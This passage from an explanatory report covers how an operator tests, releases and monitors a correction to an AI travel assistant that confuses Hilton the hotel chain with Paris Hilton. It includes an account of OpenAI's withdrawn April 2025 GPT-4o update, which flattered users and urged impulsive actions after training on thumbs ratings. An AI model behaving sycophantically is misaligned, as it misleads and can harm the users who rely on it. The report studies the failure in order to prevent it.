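| Write the tests before the repair | List the answers that should change and those that should not | A research prototype |
| Choose the least invasive repair that passes | Try an entry in the correction store before an edit to the weights | Inferred |
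| Release it to a few users | Give the corrected assistant to 1% of travellers | OpenAI's practice |
| Monitor | Read new complaints and rerun the tests | OpenAI's practice; the reruns come from the prototype |
| Keep a way back | Save the previous version of whatever changed | OpenAI's practice and research advice |
| Tell the person who reported it | Send the new answer and explain what the correction covers | Inferred from research on what users expect |

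The least invasive repair is the one that affects the fewest other answers and is easiest to undo. If the model is wrong about who runs the Hilton chain, the operator would correct a page if a page caused the error, then try a store entry, and change the weights only if neither passes the tests. A developer may still start with the weights if the model's other customers need the correction too.

### Reports that engineers can reproduce

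Most products with generative AI now ask for feedback, but little of it would help an engineer reproduce the Hilton error. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products and found that 32 collected feedback on their AI features, usually with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some of those asked to imagine a serious problem ignored the thumbs, which they took for a voting button, and looked for a menu or customer support.

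According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), developers who build on other companies' models watch inputs, outputs and app-store reviews but make relatively little effort to collect reports of AI failures, partly because they see this as outside software engineering. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom used rented models. The paper describes teams that had evaluation results but could not tell whether the instructions, the retrieval or the model was at fault. Turning retrieval off and swapping words takes little effort and helps narrow down the cause.

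A report also has to identify what the person was using. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, the person's location and the means of access, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The travel company can fill in most of these details from its own logs, along with the exact question and the pages the assistant fetched.

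Even detailed reports can be hard to use. Practitioners who reviewed users' reports for *WeAudit* (2025) found them helpful, but dozens were difficult to interpret. Some wanted users to rate the severity of each harm so that practitioners could decide which to handle first.

### The Hilton test set

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool that turns each failure into permanent tests. When a user marks an answer as wrong and explains why, the tool generates three similar inputs for the user to judge. It suggests new instructions for the model only after the user has judged these inputs. It then reruns every saved test and shows the old and new answers side by side.

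This order makes sense for the Hilton correction too, because an engineer who has already written a rule about "chain" will tend to test questions that contain "chain". The invented questions below follow the correction specification.

| Group | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt | Who runs the Hilton chain? | The chief executive |
| Rephrasings | Who's in charge at Hilton these days? | The chief executive |
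| Other languages | Wer leitet die Hilton-Kette? | The chief executive, in German |
| Implied questions | I want to complain to the head of Hilton. Whom do I write to? | The chief executive |
| Each namesake | What does Paris Hilton do? When did the Paris Hilton open? How many people live in Paris? | Facts about the woman, the hotel and the city respectively |
| Unrelated questions | Who runs Hyatt? How do I change a booking? | As good as before the repair |

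A store entry in English may not match a German question, so the old error could survive in German. A model that passes the test in Russian may still confuse the celebrity's first name with the city's name in English or French, because Russian spells the two names differently.

The assistant should write each answer in full, as it would for a traveller, because tests that supply part of the answer overstate success. Someone then has to judge hundreds of answers. In Lee and Kahng's tool, a language model judges them first and the user can overrule it. For the Hilton tests, the judging model should be given the correct answer, because it could otherwise make the same mistake it is checking for.

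Generated questions are good at finding failures. In a simulation with fixed rules for what counts as an offensive post, 63.5% of the cases that Lee and Kahng's tool generated exposed a failure, compared with 3.1% of typical inputs. Because generated cases expose failures so much more often, they can't measure how often an assistant fails in ordinary use, and the operator needs a random sample of real questions to measure that.

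### What zero failures establishes

Suppose the corrected assistant passes every test. If it would fail a fraction p of such questions, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure and about 1% after 300. If travellers ask 2,000 questions a month about who runs Hilton (an invented figure), those bounds correspond to at most about 200 and 20 wrong answers a month. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

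A faulty correction can easily pass a small test by luck. One that fails on 1 question in 20 has a 21% chance of passing a 30-question test and almost no chance of passing a 300-question test. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that three developers had tried roughly 100 queries before settling on their instructions. Even if every answer had been right, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would have been about 3%.

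The more repairs a team tests, the more likely it is that a faulty one will pass by luck. If a team tests five repairs that each fail on an average of one question in 20, the chance that at least one passes all 30 trials is about 70%. The team should therefore choose a repair with one set of questions and calculate the bound from a fresh set.

The bound applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Asking "Who runs the Hilton chain?" 300 times gives a bound on the error rate for that wording but does not test the rephrasings. Splitting 300 questions evenly among the six groups in the table gives 50 for each, so the bound for any one group is about 6%.

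### An average that hides the damage

A team that combines all its results into one accuracy figure may miss errors introduced by a correction. In a hypothetical case, a correction improves answers about the Hilton hotel company but makes the assistant attribute facts about the company to Paris Hilton.

| Group | Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 900 | 864 (96%) | 864 (96%) |
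| The hotel company | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) |
| Paris Hilton | 20 | 19 (95%) | 8 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 931 (93.1%) | 948 (94.8%) |

Average accuracy rises by 1.7 points because the company has four times as many questions as the celebrity. The problem shows up in worst-group accuracy, which falls from 60% to 40%.

Worst-group accuracy can also fail to show damage. If the company's group had started at 30%, the worst score would have risen from 30% to 40% even though answers about Paris Hilton got much worse. The operator should also compare each group's score with its score before the repair, and put more than 20 questions in the small groups.

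Average user ratings can also hide how minority groups rate a model. Frik and colleagues cite a survey by Kirk and colleagues (2024) of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which this happened.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, behaviour the company calls sycophancy. The fault came from how OpenAI used feedback in aggregate rather than from confusing entities, but the company's accounts show that a release process can miss a fault when average test results are good.

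According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and does not estimate how much each change contributed. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

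The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A travel company could likewise filter out a false claim at once and then restore the earlier version of its system.

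OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination and unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It made these promises within days of the failure, so they don't show how well the new process worked.

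After the Hilton correction, a traveller who believes Paris Hilton runs the hotels may give the right answer a thumbs-down. An operator that trains on such ratings could bring the error back.

A small release also includes very few relevant questions. If one question in 10,000 asks who runs Hilton (again an invented figure), a release that handles 100,000 questions will include about ten. Even if the assistant answers all ten correctly, the exact upper bound on its error rate is 26%. A small release can reveal broad damage, but only the targeted tests can show that the correction works.

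### Sensible repairs that add up badly

The GPT-4o changes failed in combination, although each had looked good separately. People who repair a model one detail at a time can run into a similar problem. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied it in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with 25 people who knew machine learning. Each participant worked on a classifier that decided whether film reviews were favourable. For each of 56 influential words, they saw how using or ignoring the word would affect the classifier's score on 100 reviews, then chose whether the classifier should use it.

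The average F1 score on those 100 reviews rose from 76.7 to 80.7 out of 100. On 2,500 other reviews, it fell from 77.4 to 76.3. The score people were watching therefore improved while the classifier did not. The experiment doesn't show that they made the classifier worse, because the fall could easily be due to chance. Simulations with three datasets and three types of classifier showed no general benefit either. Wu and colleagues tested only the selection of words and phrases for simple classifiers, and caution that other kinds of repair may have different results.

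Repairs to a language model can also interfere with one another. Suppose the travel company adds three rules after three complaints. "Hilton" with "chain" means the company, "Paris Hilton" with "brand" means the celebrity, and "the Paris Hilton" means a hotel. Each rule passes its own tests, but all three apply when a traveller asks, "Does the Paris Hilton brand belong to the Hilton chain?", and the second and third give "Paris Hilton" different meanings.

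Twenty rules form 190 pairs, so nobody will write a test for every combination. Rerunning the whole test set after each repair is more realistic. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise checking that each update is beneficial overall and does not undo earlier ones, and they cite the principle that people should be able to reverse a change. The operator should also hide some tests from the engineers who make the repairs, and replace a hidden test once an engineer has adjusted a repair to pass it.

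### When the model or the index changes

A correction that passes every test can still be undone later, for example by an update to the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each involved new post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training). A company may therefore use a model whose weights change several times under the same name. The table lists what could undo each kind of correction, inferred from how the corrections work.

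| Correction | What could undo it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or an edit | A new model trained without the change | The specification and training examples |
| A switched-off feature | A new model with different internal features | The texts that revealed the feature |
| A removed page or corrected tag | A rebuilt index that brings back the old one | A list of removed pages and corrected tags |
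| A correction store | A new search model that scores matches differently | The entries and their test questions |
| A written condition | A new model that interprets it differently | The rule and its tests |

A store entry can stop working when another component changes, even if no one edits the entry. For example, the question "Who's the boss at Hilton?" might score 0.66 with the old search model and 0.47 with its replacement. If the threshold is 0.5, the correction would no longer apply. The operator should run the full test set before switching any component, and keep the old version available until the new one passes. A company that rents its model can do this only if the developer offers both versions for a while.

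A correction can also remain in use after the fact it contains has changed. If Hilton changes its chief executive, for example, an old entry in the correction store could override an accurate web page. The operator should therefore regularly check each entry's source and the expected answers in the tests.

A new model may also no longer need the correction. The operator can check by switching it off and running the tests. If the error does not return in 300 varied questions, removing the correction leaves one fewer rule that could conflict with others.

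### Telling the reporter and other developers

Some of the eBay users Frik and colleagues interviewed doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix the problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing people what improved after an update. Neither paper examined people falsely accused in a model's output, who have a stronger reason to want an answer. A useful reply would include the measured change in the error rate, the product that changed and how to report the error again. It would be more accurate to write "We found no errors in 300 tests" than "We have fixed it".

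The same association may exist in other companies' models, because they learned from many of the same web pages. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds a flaw has to notify each company separately. The forms also differ in length, with 7 fields in one of OpenAI's and 53 in the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports.

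FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts, has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool directs to the appropriate authorities. The tool then produces a standard report that users can send to several developers and incident databases at once. It accepts every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet caused harm, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It seems better suited to researchers and companies than to a traveller who received one wrong answer.

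*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from people who believe a particular system has harmed them, then using the pool to evaluate that system. This could help with entity confusion because a court reporter, a musician and a publisher each see only their own case. With their complaints together, the developer might notice that the system often merges people or companies that share a name or appear on the same pages, and could look for the common cause instead of correcting one name at a time. The pool would still leave out people who never learn what the system said about them.
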